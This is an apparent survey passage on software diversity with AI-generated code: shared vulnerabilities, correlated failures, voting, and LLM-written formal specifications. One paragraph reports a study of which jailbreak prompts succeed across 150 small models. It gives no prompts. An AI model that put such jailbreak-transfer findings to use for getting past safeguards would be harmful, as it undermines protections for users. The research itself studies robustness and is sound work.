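*Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) gave three models identical prompts for small automation scripts and found only three vulnerabilities that appeared in just one model's scripts. Every script that watched a folder for changes, for example, had a flaw that could expose files outside that folder. The study concludes that the models converge on similar ways of writing such scripts. *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code* (2025) found a similar consistency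 and infers that training data is its most likely origin. Neither result shows whether the shared flaws come from training or from the task, because a person given the same prompts might well leave the same flaws.

In *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software*, Kordonsky, Levi and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that flaws depend partly on the model. They had six models write web applications and ran automatic scanners on the code. For each model, they made a table linking visible features, such as a login page or a file upload, to the flaws that tended to accompany them. They then used the tables to predict flaws in new applications.

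When Kordonsky and colleagues used the wrong model's table, the share of flaws they predicted fell by 16.4 percentage points, or by a factor of 1.36, which implies a fall from about 62 per cent to about 46 per cent. If flaws depended only on the task, any model's table would have worked equally well. The wrong tables still worked fairly well, so the models also had many flaws in common, but this could be because of shared training or because some features are hard to program securely. The scanners also made mistakes, and in a manual check, 74 per cent of the reports from the one used for these figures were genuine.

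### Changing the training

Chang and colleagues came closest to the experiment needed to separate these explanations. They started with 75 small models of about a billion parameters each, which other researchers had trained from scratch, three on each of 25 datasets. They made two copies of each model and gave both the same safety training, but with the examples in a different order. They then tested all 150 models on 3,212 jailbreak prompts, which are meant to trick a model into answering harmful requests, and recorded how often each prompt succeeded.

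| What the two models share | Correlation between the prompts that succeed |
|---|---|
| Initial training run and data | 0.984 |
| Data, but separate training runs | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

Training on the same data raised the correlation by only 0.03, while starting from the same trained model raised it by a further 0.17. But the datasets may have contained much of the same text, since datasets are distinguished partly by how their creators filtered and mixed their sources. All the models in the table also had the same safety training and basic design.

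Some jailbreak prompts worked on nearly every model and others on almost none, which explains much of the agreement between separately trained models. When Chang and colleagues estimated and removed this effect for 1,212 of the prompts, the extra correlation from a shared training run rose from 0.21 to 0.53. The experiment shows that the training run causally affects which jailbreaks work, but larger models may behave differently when they write code.

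Evidence on lineage is weaker. *TokenPrint* (2026) measured how far models' likeliest next words overlap. With chance overlap subtracted, the scores were 0.35 for models trained on identical data, 0.28 for models of the same lineage and 0.17 for unrelated models. These scores measure similar output in general, not shared errors. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) tested whether distillation explains a similarity in how small models represent information internally and found no sign that it does. No comparable experiment has varied the training data or the teacher model and counted coincident failures in programs.

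### Do better models err more alike?

Kim et al. and Goel et al. found that models' errors become more alike as the models improve. Nogueira et al. seem to have found the opposite in contest programs, where stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. The studies measured different things, so both findings could be true.

Kim and colleagues asked how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Nogueira and colleagues scored each pair of programs with a version of Knight and Leveson's z, based on how many tests both programs failed, regardless of whether their wrong outputs matched. Strong models might fail the same tests less often than weak ones but produce the same wrong output more often when both fail a test.

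Goel and colleagues compared models of similar accuracy, while the contest study also paired strong models with weak ones. The difference matters because the contest study's score is lower when one program fails much more often than the other. Suppose a weak program fails five of ten tests, and a strong program fails only one test, which is among those five. The score is only 1, even though the weak program shares every failure of the strong one. If both programs failed the same five tests, the score would be 3.

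The lowest-scoring pair in the contest study, at 0.80, was GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which were unequal in strength. GPT-OSS passed every test with 80 per cent of its programs, and Gemini 2.0 Flash with 45 per cent. One of the highest scores, 2.40, came from two weak models. The score is undefined for a program that passes every test, so the result for GPT-OSS depends on at most a fifth of its programs.

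Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues used large collections of models available by 2025, whereas the contest study used twelve models, some of them newer. Twelve is too few to separate the effect of ability from the effects of company, size or training method, and all three findings are correlational. Nogueira and colleagues have published their programs and test results, so others could restrict the comparison to models of similar accuracy and count both shared failures and identical wrong outputs.

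## Which differences between AI implementers reduce shared failures?

Using different language models reduces shared failures more than changing the programming language does, and rewording the prompt makes almost no difference. Nogueira and colleagues found this in a July 2026 study of 224 programming problems. Even with different models, voting produced less than half the gain it would have if failures had been independent, and no combination was more reliable than the best model alone. Pairing a model with a human author, or requiring different algorithms, may reduce shared failures further, but there is less evidence for both.

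### 224 problems and twelve models

Nogueira and colleagues started with 1,651 contest problems with human-written solutions and programs from earlier models. They dropped 342 problems that were too easy, because failures can overlap only if programs sometimes fail. They also dropped 824 that were too hard, 255 with short solutions and 6 with more than one valid output. For each remaining problem, they prepared ten ordinary tests and about 21 edge cases, such as the largest input the problem allows.

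The twelve models included GPT-4.1-mini, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-OSS, but none of the largest commercial systems. For each problem, each model wrote five programs for every combination of five languages (Python, C++, Java, C and Rust) and three prompts. The prompts were a plain statement of the task, an instruction to reason step by step, and a request for an unconventional solution. This makes 900 programs per problem, or about 200,000 in all.

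The researchers used three basic tests as an acceptance test. About 41 per cent of the programs failed it, 40 per cent passed every test in the study, and 19 per cent passed the basic tests but failed others. Repeating the analysis with stricter and looser filters led to the same main conclusions.

### How much the failures overlapped

To measure overlap, the researchers compared programs in pairs. Suppose that two programs take the same T tests, that one fails F₁ of them and the other F₂, and that both fail on O. If the failures fell on the tests at random, the expected overlap would be

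E = F₁F₂ / T,

and the score is the distance between the actual and the expected overlap, in standard deviations:

Z = (O − E) / √V, where V = F₁F₂(T − F₁)(T − F₂) / (T²(T − 1)).

For example, suppose one program fails four of ten tests and another fails three, all among those four. The expected overlap is 4 × 3 / 10 = 1.2, and V is 4 × 3 × 6 × 7 / (100 × 9) = 0.56. The score is (3 − 1.2) / √0.56, or about 2.4. An overlap this large would happen by chance one time in 30. If the programs shared only one failure, the score would be about −0.3, because one is slightly below the expected 1.2.

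The average score was 2.04 on ordinary tests, and about 66 per cent of pairs overlapped significantly more than chance predicts. On edge cases the average rose to 3.39 and the proportion to 72 per cent. The average rose partly because there were more edge cases than ordinary tests. Two programs that fail exactly the same tests out of T get the maximum score of √(T − 1), which is 3 for the ten ordinary tests and about 4.4 for the 21 edge cases. Dividing by these maximums gives correlations of roughly 0.68 and 0.77, so failures overlap more on edge cases, but the difference is smaller than in the raw scores.

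The score also assumes that all tests of one kind are equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee showed that unequal difficulty makes even unrelated programs fail together, so a positive score does not prove that the models share a particular weakness. Comparing scores within the study is safer, because every group of programs ran on the same tests. Pairs of programs from the same model scored 0.36 higher on average than pairs from different models, while pairs written with the same prompt scored only 0.03 higher than pairs written with different prompts.

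### How much voting helped

The researchers then simulated majority voting. Reliability, the proportion of systems whose majority passed every test for the problem, was 0.88 for one version, 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. (The 0.88 is hard to square with the filter's results, since only 68 per cent of the accepted programs passed every test. Averaging by problem or leaving out edge cases might explain the gap.)

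A small rise could mean that failures overlap or that there was little left to improve, so Nogueira and colleagues also calculated how much of the available gain voting achieved. Suppose three programs each fail one of ten tests, so none is correct alone. If their failures were independent, a majority would pass any given test with probability 0.972 and all ten with probability 0.972¹⁰, or about 0.75. If voting actually produced a correct system for a third of such trios, it would achieve 0.33/0.75, or 0.44, of the available gain.

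In the study, voting achieved 43% of the available gain with three versions and 44% with five. The table shows how this share depended on what the versions had in common.

| | Three versions, same | Three versions, mixed | Five versions, same | Five versions, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Language | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Prompt | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

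With three versions, each of the twelve models gained proportionally more reliability from being combined with other models than with more of its own programs. Yet systems built from one model were more reliable on average, at 0.92 for three versions and 0.94 for five, compared with 0.90 and 0.91 for mixed systems. Strong models had more programs that passed the filter, so they supplied more of the single-model systems and raised the average for those systems.

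The benefit of combining two models varied widely. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash achieved 0.59 of the available gain with three versions and 0.69 with five, the best result of any pair. Two weak models, Ministral 3 and the smaller Qwen2.5-Coder, did worse with five versions voting than their programs did individually. The most reliable pair, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS, had a reliability of 0.97, but GPT-OSS alone reached 0.98.

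### One fault behind many patterns

Nogueira and colleagues read about 650 partly correct programs for fifteen problems. They chose the problems mainly because the programs' failures overlapped unusually much or unusually little. In the problems with little overlap, programs that failed on different inputs often had the same underlying fault.

One problem asks whether certain values on a grid are connected, which depends on where they lie. The 34 partly correct programs had 16 different failure patterns, but most made the same mistake of relying on overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, instead of where the values lie. Different shortcuts of this kind fail on different grids. Half of the programs came from two models.

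Majority voting can still help with such programs, because it works whenever most versions are right on an input, whatever causes the others to fail. But if later inputs include many grids on which all the shortcuts fail, the versions will start failing together and the benefit will shrink. A low overlap score on one set of tests is therefore weak evidence of how rarely the versions will fail together on other kinds of input.

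Where overlap was high, the shared fault was usually obvious. In one problem, many programs did a long calculation step by step instead of using a direct formula, and ran out of time on the same large inputs. In another, programs reserved too much memory for local variables and crashed.

### Why the studies disagree about language

Almeida and colleagues found that pairing a C++ program with a Java program could make their failures overlap less than expected by chance. But in the coding-agent experiment, more than half of the pairs of faulty programs in different languages failed on exactly the same inputs. Nogueira and colleagues found a modest benefit.

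The tasks explain part of the disagreement. The agents' main fault was a geometry mistake, which is equally wrong in Rust and Pascal. Changing the language can help more with faults that depend on the language. For example, a large local array can crash a C program by overflowing the stack, a small area of memory for function calls, but Java stores arrays elsewhere.

The studies also used different methods. Nogueira and colleagues averaged over 224 problems and included many programs that failed several tests. The largest language effect in Almeida and colleagues' study comes from one problem, 3n+1, and from pools in which nearly every program was perfect. Based on the pool sizes, this result rests on about 80 joint failures, counted over every pair of programs and every input, compared with about 175 expected if failures were independent. If one C++ program and one Java program had both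 failed on another hundred inputs, the advantage would have disappeared.

The choice of languages also matters. Almeida and colleagues found that, in the human-written programs, combining closely related languages such as C and C++ usually helped least. But using a language that a model writes badly adds failures, as happened with many models and Pascal. Changing the language is worth trying when the likely faults involve memory, number formats or libraries, but it does little to protect against misunderstanding the problem.

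### Asking for a different algorithm

Asking for an unconventional solution had almost no effect in Nogueira and colleagues' study, but more specific instructions can change the algorithm. In *DivAlgo*, Jangra and Muresan (2026) had 24 models write 50 programs for each of 1,000 contest problems. They estimated the number of distinct algorithms with a score that ranges from 1, if all the programs are alike, to the number of programs, if they are all completely different. Human programs scored 14.3 on average and the most varied model's programs scored 4.8, even though there were typically only about 25 human programs per problem.

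Jangra and Muresan then tried ways to get more variety, such as telling a model to write a solution different from those it had already produced. The best method reached about 70 per cent of the human score. Combining ordinary answers from all 24 models gave less variety than prompting one model well, because the models tended to choose the approach most popular with people.

Jangra and Muresan measured differences between algorithms, not between failures, so their result does not contradict the finding that mixing models reduces shared failures. Their score is also approximate, because it relies on a small model trained on larger models' judgements of which programs were alike, and it matched such judgements only moderately well.

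Different algorithms can contain the same mistake, but a well-chosen one may avoid it. In the launch interceptor problem, a program could first check whether a circle with the triangle's longest side as its diameter contains all three points, and calculate the circle through the points only if it does not. This method gives the right answer for flat triangles, which caused the agents' most common fault. However, an engineer who knew to require this method would already know about this fault.

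A human programmer may also take a different approach from a model. Almeida and colleagues found that the benefit depends on always pairing one human program with one model program. On the 3n+1 problem, pairs drawn at random from a combined pool improved reliability 561-fold, less than a tenth of the improvement from these mixed pairs, because many of the random pairs were two human programs with overlapping failures.

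### Variants of an existing program

Engineers can also ask a model to rewrite an existing program. In *Galápagos*, Ron, Gaspar and colleagues (2024) used this approach to guard against miscompilation, in which a faulty compiler turns correct source code into an incorrect program. They took 30 short C functions from open-source projects and had GPT-4o write ten variants of each in C and ten in Go.

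Their tool, also called Galápagos, compiles each variant, runs the project's tests and then tries to prove that the variant matches the original on every input. Of the 600 variants, 455 passed the tests and 170 were proved to match. The proof tool could not handle some of the others, but some were wrong. One variant passed its tests but returned about 7 billion on an input for which the original returns 13 trillion.

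The tool combines the original with its variants and stops the program if any output differs. In tests on three known bugs in the Clang compiler, each bug made the original function return a wrong value but did not affect the variants, so the combined program stopped instead of passing on the error. But a compiler can undo the differences between variants. For one encryption function, five different C variants became identical machine code after the compiler optimised them.

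This method doesn't protect against mistakes in the original program. If the original mishandles an input, a variant that handles it correctly will fail the proof, and Galápagos will discard it. The surviving variants protect against much the same kind of fault as the 777's different compilers, while versions written separately from a specification may avoid one another's design errors.

### At least one right answer is not a majority

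Some research on combining coding models reports much larger gains than voting achieves. In *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair*, Vallecillos-Ruiz, Hort and Moonen (2025) had ten small models each write ten possible repairs for 525 bugs in Java projects. The best model repaired 112 bugs. Counting every bug that at least one model repaired, the ten models together repaired 205, or 83 per cent more.

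To get this benefit, someone has to find the right repair among a hundred candidates. The researchers allowed themselves to test ten per bug and compared ways of choosing them:

| Ten candidates chosen | Bugs repaired |
|---|---|
| The ten most similar to the other candidates | 25 |
| One from each model | 97 |
| Ten that differ as much as possible | 164 |

Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues call the poor result of choosing similar candidates a "popularity trap", because models often produce similar wrong repairs. The comparison exaggerates the problem, though, since testing ten near-copies is little better than testing one. When the researchers gave two models five candidates each, 17 of the 45 possible pairs repaired fewer bugs than the better model did alone. Choosing varied candidates let every pair repair more bugs than its better model did alone.

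All of these gains depend on having a test suite to identify a good repair. A voter in a running system has only the versions' outputs, so one correct version among three is not enough. Correct answers can also be outvoted outside programming. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time.

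### More versions or one better version?

An engineer who wants several versions should change the model first. This change has been tested on the most problems, though the circle fault still appeared in programs from several companies' models. Using a human author may help more, but the direct evidence comes from three short contest problems, and human-written versions are expensive. Requiring a different algorithm is cheap and promising, but its effect on failures is largely untested. Changing the programming language helps with some kinds of fault. Raising the temperature adds some variety among one model's programs but spoils many of them, and rewording the prompt in general terms has very little effect.

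Using a better model may reduce failures more than any of these differences. In Nogueira and colleagues' study, voting among five versions reduced the proportion of incorrect systems from 12 per cent to 9 per cent, while using GPT-OSS alone reduced it to 2 per cent. Finding the best model for the task takes an engineer one round of testing, whereas five versions have to run for the life of the system.

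Extra testing can also remove faults that voting leaves in place. A program with the coding agents' circle fault has a 95 per cent chance of failing at least one of about 7,150 random tests. If engineers rejected every program that failed and generated another, the chance that an accepted program has the fault would fall from 37.5 per cent to about 3 per cent. Voting among three untested versions would lower the chance of a faulty result only to 31 per cent.

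Computers can run 7,150 tests quickly, but the results are hard to check without an oracle, a trusted program to compare them with. The launch interceptor problem had one, but a new application usually doesn't. An extra version then looks more attractive, because it takes little effort to write and can outvote an unusually bad program that testing missed.

Writing the versions now takes the smallest share of the resources, which makes Hatton's condition of equal total effort easier to meet. But in the Galápagos experiment, two versions took about twice as long to run as one. Engineers must also update every version when the requirements change, and investigate disagreements between versions in service. For most software, those resources would be better spent testing a single program from the strongest available model. A second program, from a different model, is easier to justify where a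 wrong output is much more harmful than a stoppage, because the pair can stop when its outputs disagree.

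## Do several readings of a specification protect against misreading it?

Several readings of a specification can expose careless mistakes, gaps and ambiguous wording, but not a requirement that is clearly stated and wrong. They also usually don't expose a misreading that most readers would make. N-version programming duplicates the program but not the specification, so every version will have the specification's omissions even if engineers vary the model, the language and the algorithm. Knight and Leveson wrote in 1986 that versions have no chance of avoiding common design faults unless the specifications are redundant and independent too.

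### Faults that survive testing

Specification faults make up a growing share of a project's remaining faults, because testing tends to remove the others first. In the German reactor experiment, they were more than half of the faults left after acceptance testing. Bishop attributes them mainly to gaps and ambiguities in the specification, which led programmers to make wrong design choices that others could easily make too. In ten cases, two of the three versions had the same fault, which is enough to outvote a correct third version.

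In early versions from the Project on Diverse Software, some pairs of faults caused failures together more often than chance predicts, and most of these pairs came from known problems in the requirements. The programmers filled other gaps in the requirements in different ways, which led to faults in only one version, and the researchers found these differences by comparing outputs. Bishop counts this scrutiny as a benefit of N-version programming, but expects it to reveal only inconsistencies, ambiguities and omissions.

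### Writing the specification more than once

Some early researchers used multiple specifications as well as multiple programs. Knight and Leveson describe a project in which Ramamoorthy and colleagues produced two independent specifications in a formal language and used mathematical techniques to check them against each other. They repaired the discrepancies before anyone wrote the programs. This catches a mistake that appears in only one specification, but if both contain the same mistake, the check misses it and every version inherits it.

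Kelly and Avizienis reported 21 related faults in an experiment that used three specifications, each in a different notation. One person wrote all three specifications, and Knight and Leveson called their independence "syntactic only". Writing in a new notation may force the author to specify a case that ordinary prose would leave unstated, but it does not correct the author's misunderstanding of the problem.

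Bishop concludes from these experiments that fairly formal notations reduced gaps and ambiguities, but that the value of several specifications was less clear. Two specifications may differ by accident, and then the versions will disagree even if every programmer follows instructions. He expected engineers to use one good method unless they could prove that their specifications were equivalent. Language models and automatic provers have since made it much easier to write several specifications and compare them.

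### Proving a program against the wrong definition

A formal specification states in mathematical logic what a program must do. Formal verification means proving, in a form that software can check, that a program meets its specification on every input the specification allows.

The proof cannot show that the specification matches what anyone wanted. Consider two possible definitions of when three points fit inside a circle of radius r:

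- Some centre lies at a distance of at most r from each of the points.
- Some centre lies at the same distance from all three points, and that distance is at most r.

The upper definition is right. The lower one describes the circle that passes through the points, which was the coding agents' most common mistake. Verification against the lower definition would accept a program with this mistake and reject a correct one. Three programs verified this way in three languages would all give the same wrong answer for a flat triangle, so the voter would detect no disagreement. In the coding-agent experiment, 30 of the 48 programs did not have this fault and could outvote those that did, but verification against the lower definition would have rejected those 30.

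Specifications can also be too weak or too strict. *Spec-Harness* (2026) describes a function that swaps the case of a letter and leaves other characters alone. A language model wrote a specification for it, and the verifier found no errors. But the specification required only that a lower-case letter become some capital letter, so a program that turned "a" into "Q" would have passed. The specification was also too strict, because it excluded valid inputs such as "+". Programs that pass a weak specification can still give different outputs, so comparing those outputs may reveal a fault that verification missed.

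### How often models write the wrong specification

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, tested three models on 903 faulty C programs that people had written for programming contests. Each model received a requirement in ordinary language and a faulty program, and had to write a formal specification. The prompt did not mention the fault. Because the program does not meet the requirement, it should fail verification against a specification that captures the requirement.

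| Result | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek-v4-pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct specification | 222 | 235 | 219 |
| Wrong specification, program fails verification | 103 | 156 | 109 |
| Specification matches the program's fault, program passes | 48 | 27 | 36 |
| Specification too weak, program passes | 35 | 6 | 33 |
| Unclassified | 82 | 303 | 116 |
| Syntax or type errors | 413 | 176 | 390 |

Each model wrote a correct specification for about a quarter of the programs. The most dangerous were the 185 that let a faulty program pass, 111 of which reproduced the program's fault. The figures are approximate because the researchers classified specifications by running tests, and the results agreed only moderately with human judgements of a sample. Many of GPT-5.5's specifications were too complex to classify, so it may have done better than its figures in the table. The models also ran with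 their reasoning modes switched off.

Models can copy a program's fault into its specification. Hiding the program from whoever writes the specification could prevent this, but it also makes it harder to supply the details about loops and memory that a verifier often needs. On 500 correct programs, 18 per cent of specifications passed verification when the models were given the requirement and the program, and 9 per cent passed when they were given only the requirement and the program's inputs and output. Wang and colleagues also had each model work out the intended behaviour from the requirement before it used the code. This raised the total number of correct specifications for faulty programs only from 676 to 680, out of 2,709. Adding rounds of repair raised it to 799.

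The three models had similar totals but did not necessarily make the same mistakes. They could all have been right about the same quarter of the programs, or each about a different quarter. A second model would help only to the extent that the quarters differed. No published study seems to have given several models the same requirements and counted how often their formal specifications shared an error.

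Mistakes in formalisation tend to recur, so different readings are likely to share some of them. *Finding Common Mistakes In Modelling With Mathematical Formalisms Using LLMs* (2026) compared 6,106 wrong formulas in propositional logic with correct ones. 21 kinds of correction accounted for 66 per cent of the pairs.

### Comparing specifications by proof

A solver is a program that works out whether logical formulas can be true, and it can often prove that two formal specifications are equivalent. Engineers can therefore generate many specifications, group the equivalent ones and choose the largest group. This is a form of voting, so they can still choose a wrong specification if enough of the specifications share the same mistake.

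*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that must return the last position at which a list decreases, or −1 if it never does. Of 30 specifications from one model, only five were correct. Eight others shared a wrong meaning, which allowed −1 for any list, and they won the vote. For the list 6, 0, 1, 2, 3, the right answer is 1, counting positions from 0. A faulty program that never checks position 1 returns −1 for this list and still meets the winning specification.

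Dai and colleagues tried to make a model's mistakes less alike by changing the notation. Their tool cuts the model's first attempts into fragments and builds two small formal languages from them, designed so that the same specification has a different structure in each. The model writes specifications in both languages, and the tool accepts a specification only if a solver proves it equivalent to one written in the other language.

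This modestly reduced shared mistakes. On basic programming tasks, two wrong specifications in the same ordinary notation had the same meaning 25.2 per cent of the time, compared with 21.9 per cent for wrong specifications in the two special languages. On contest problems, the rate fell from 10.1 to 5.7 per cent. All these comparisons were between specifications from one model.

The accepted specifications were correct more often than those chosen by voting, but between 19 and 50 per cent of them, depending on the model and the tasks, were still not correct by the researchers' tests. The method also accepted a specification less often, for 30 per cent of the basic tasks compared with 73 per cent for voting. The initial attempts included a correct specification for only 39 per cent of those tasks, so voting probably accepted wrong ones for many of the rest.

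When correct specifications are rare, the equivalence of two specifications is weak evidence that they are correct. Suppose two authors each specify a quarter of the requirements correctly, independently of each other, and two wrong specifications of the same requirement are equivalent a quarter of the time. Both authors are right on 0.25², or 6 per cent, of the requirements, and they agree on a wrong meaning for 0.75² × 0.25, or 14 per cent. More than two-thirds of the equivalent pairs are therefore wrong. If each author were right nine times in ten, only about one equivalent pair in 300 would be wrong.

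Voting also does not test whether a specification is too weak or too strict. *Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) discusses the requirement that all requests to a payment service be authenticated. One candidate specification requires both sides to present certificates, while a weaker one accepts any valid credential. Under the weaker specification, the service could accept requests that the requirement's author wanted to block.

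Acar and Goldweber use a solver to order candidate specifications by strictness. A language model then judges, one step at a time, whether the extra cases a weaker candidate allows would still satisfy the requirement. In 20 cloud-security cases judged by experts, this method never chose an unsafe specification, while majority voting did so in five. That sample is small, and in a further 152 cases the researchers confirmed at least three choices that were too weak. The method is guaranteed to be safe only if the model never wrongly approves a step, so a consistent misreading by the model can still lead to an unsafe choice.

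Separate readings can differ even when the text contains only simple numerical conditions. Maji (2026), in *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, used 96 documents describing who may join a clinical trial. One model turned the conditions, such as age limits, into a formal rule. A second model wrote a program from its own reading, without seeing the limits in the rule. A verifier then checked the program against the rule.

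| Model that wrote the rule | Model that wrote the program | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | 59% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-4.1-mini | 53% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-nano | 14% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | GPT-5.4-mini | 34% |

When GPT-4.1-mini did both jobs, agreement fell from 79 per cent for documents with up to three conditions to 15 per cent for those with eight or more. The instructions probably caused some of the disagreement, since Maji asked for a literal reading for the rule but an interpretation of the trial's intent for the program. Maji had no correct answers to compare the readings with, so the results cannot show which reading was right or how many agreements were shared misreadings.

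In an earlier trial, Maji had given both roles the same list of facts, already extracted from the text. This time 50 of 52 programs passed on the first attempt. Any error in that list would have entered both the rule and the program, and the proof would still have succeeded.

### Disagreement as a sign of ambiguity

When separate readings disagree, the text may need rewriting, as with the angle conditions that Ron and colleagues found ambiguous. But disagreement does not prove that the wording is at fault, since the agents' programs also disagreed about circles, where only one answer was right.

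In *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, Hall and Eiers (2026) looked for ambiguity in 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine. They had a model formalise each requirement several times and used a solver to compare the results. If two versions differed, the solver produced a specific case that showed the difference. For a permitted temperature range of 33 to 40°C, for example, one version might allow exactly 33°C and another forbid it.

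This procedure flagged 12 of the 64 requirements. The model then rewrote them, and its new formalisations of each requirement all had the same meaning. The model now interprets the wording consistently, but its interpretation may be wrong, so Hall and Eiers pass the rewritten requirements to a person for review.

A small sample of programs can easily miss an ambiguity. Suppose 10 per cent of a model's programs follow the less common of two readings. Five programs will all follow the same reading with probability 0.9⁵ + 0.1⁵, or about 59 per cent. With 20 programs, the probability falls to 12 per cent. Sampling more programs does not help if the model's programs always follow the same reading. *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Problem Descriptions for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025) describes an ambiguous instruction to remove repeated edges from a graph. An example supplied with the instruction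 made the intended reading clear, but all 20 programs from DeepSeek-V3 followed the other reading.

Changing the notation can produce a reading that repeated sampling rarely does. One of Dai and colleagues' tasks asks whether a word or any of its rotations occurs inside another word, but leaves the answer for an empty word undefined. In ordinary notation, 13 of the 22 valid specifications required the answer "true" for an empty word, and two required "false". In one of the special languages, eight of ten specifications required "false", and in the other, all ten required "true". Using only one of the special languages would have made the task look almost unambiguous.

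Asking a model directly whether a requirement is ambiguous is less reliable. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026) reports that only about half of the requirements that models flagged as ambiguous actually were. If half the requirements in such a test are ambiguous, a model could match that figure by flagging all of them.

### What a different author can expose

The argument for having one author write the program and another the specification is that they are unlikely to make the same mistake. The argument is most convincing for careless slips. If one author reverses a comparison or forgets a boundary, another reading will probably differ, even if it comes from the same model. A different author can also expose ambiguous wording by interpreting it differently, though someone still has to find out which interpretation is intended.

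The argument is weaker for mistakes that many authors tend to make. Suppose specification authors confused the two circles in 37.5 per cent of cases, as the coding agents did, and did so independently of whoever wrote the program. The specification and the program would both be right in 39 per cent of cases and both wrong in 14 per cent. Verification would reject the rest, but 26 per cent of the programs that passed would still have the fault. The true figure could be lower, because the correct definition of fitting in a circle needs no formula for the radius and so may be easier to write than the program.

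A human author may avoid a model's habitual mistakes but will make others. *ReForm* (2025) found errors of meaning in 16.4 per cent of the human-written formal statements in miniF2F, a collection of mathematical problems, and in 38.5 per cent of those in another collection, ProofNet. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) found ambiguities and inconsistencies in its benchmarks for translating English into temporal logic, which describes how a system behaves over time, and removed 48 per cent of the data. Mathematical problems differ from software requirements, so the error rates in *ReForm* may not apply to software, but a human-written specification also needs checking.

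*FOL-Proof* (2026) replaces the second author with conventional linguistic analysis. It derives possible logical meanings from a sentence's structure, and a solver compares them with the language model's formula. If the comparison is inconclusive, the tool gives no verdict. This analysis is unlikely to repeat a mistake that a model learned in training, but it uses only the sentence and cannot tell whether the requirement is sensible.

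Readers may also not notice when the document omits a fact. For example, two authors who perfectly formalised the specification for Ariane 5's inertial units would both have left out the rocket's trajectory. To find such errors, someone has to use information from outside the document, which can be just a few inputs with known answers. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), tests of this kind exposed specifications by Claude Opus 4.5 that were too weak but that the verifier had accepted.

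Bishop recommends protecting against wrong requirements by making whole systems differ in function. For example, one system could shut down a reactor when the temperature is too high, and another when the pressure is too high. If the engineers set the wrong temperature limit, the pressure system might still stop the reactor in time.

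## Can agreement between versions show that a program is right?

Agreement between versions cannot show that a program is right, because programs with the same fault can agree on a wrong answer. Comparing versions is still a good way to find faults, because a disagreement usually means that at least one program is wrong, and an engineer can notice it without knowing the right answer.

### Testing without knowing the answer

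In back-to-back testing, engineers investigate only the inputs on which the versions disagree. Vouk and McAllister (1990), in *Software Reliability Through Fault-Avoidance and Fault-Tolerance*, explain that if even one version gives a different answer, the engineers check every version for faults, since the majority may be wrong. They fix the faults they find and repeat the tests until the versions agree. The search can also turn up faults that the tests did not trigger, because the engineers reread the code.

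Comparing versions requires no oracle, so a computer can check their answers against each other on millions of inputs without human help. Vouk and McAllister list Airbus, Intel and the SAS Institute among the users of such comparisons. At Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory, a discrepancy between accounting programs running in parallel was the first sign that a hacker had broken in.

Knight and Leveson describe two early experiments in which the researchers assumed that an output was correct if both versions produced it, and did not check it in any other way. Those experiments could not have revealed a fault that made both versions give the same wrong answer.

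### How often an agreed answer is wrong

Suppose two programs are each wrong on 10 per cent of inputs, and give the same wrong answer whenever both are wrong. (If the output is a single yes or no, they always do, because only one wrong answer is possible.) The table shows what happens as their failures overlap more.

| Both wrong | Both right | Programs disagree | Programs agree | Share of agreed answers that are wrong |
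|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent failures) | 81% | 18% | 82% | 1/82, or about 1.2% |
| 4% | 84% | 12% | 88% | 4/88, or about 4.5% |
| 10% (identical failures) | 90% | 0% | 100% | 10% |

The tester sees only how often the programs disagree. As their errors overlap more, the programs disagree less often and look more reliable, even though each is wrong as often as before and more of the agreed answers are wrong.

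The tester can't calculate the failure rate from the disagreements either. If two equally reliable programs disagree on 12 per cent of inputs and are never wrong together, each is wrong on 6 per cent. But any shared failures add to that 6 per cent without causing more disagreements, so each program's true failure rate could be anywhere from 6 to 94 per cent.

### How much overlap testing can tolerate

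Knight reported work with Susan Brilliant on how shared failures slow down back-to-back testing. Suppose a fault makes a program fail with probability p on each random input, and on a fraction r of those failures every other version gives the same wrong answer. In the worst case, the average number of tests needed to expose the fault is

1 / ((1 − r)p),

compared with 1/p for a tester with a perfect oracle. If a fault causes one failure in a million inputs, a tester with an oracle needs about 3 million tests for a 95 per cent chance of finding it. Back-to-back testing needs about 6 million if the other versions hide half of the failures, and about 150 million if they hide 98 per cent. Since automatic comparisons are cheap, Brilliant and Knight concluded that the method is almost as good as having an oracle unless r is very close to one. When r equals one, it never finds the fault.

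In the students' 1986 launch interceptor programs, two faults very rarely caused failures on exactly the same inputs. This was common among the coding agents' programs, and any two with the circle fault would probably have given the same wrong answer whenever it caused a failure. Back-to-back testing, which compares the outputs of different versions, may therefore work better for the students' programs than for the agents'.

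Even so, comparing the agents' programs during testing would deal with the circle fault better than voting in service, because comparison can expose a fault if just one version is free of it, while voting needs a majority of fault-free versions. With three programs picked at random, those with the circle fault would win the vote 31 per cent of the time. Comparison would miss the fault only if all three had it, which would happen less than 5 per cent of the time.

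Shared faults matter least when engineers want to know only whether a change has broken something. After moving a program to a different computer, for example, they can compare the outputs of the old and new versions. Both versions may contain the same old fault, but the test is meant to find new ones. Vouk and McAllister expect faults introduced by such changes to be random, and therefore easy to expose by comparison.

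### Correct programs that disagree

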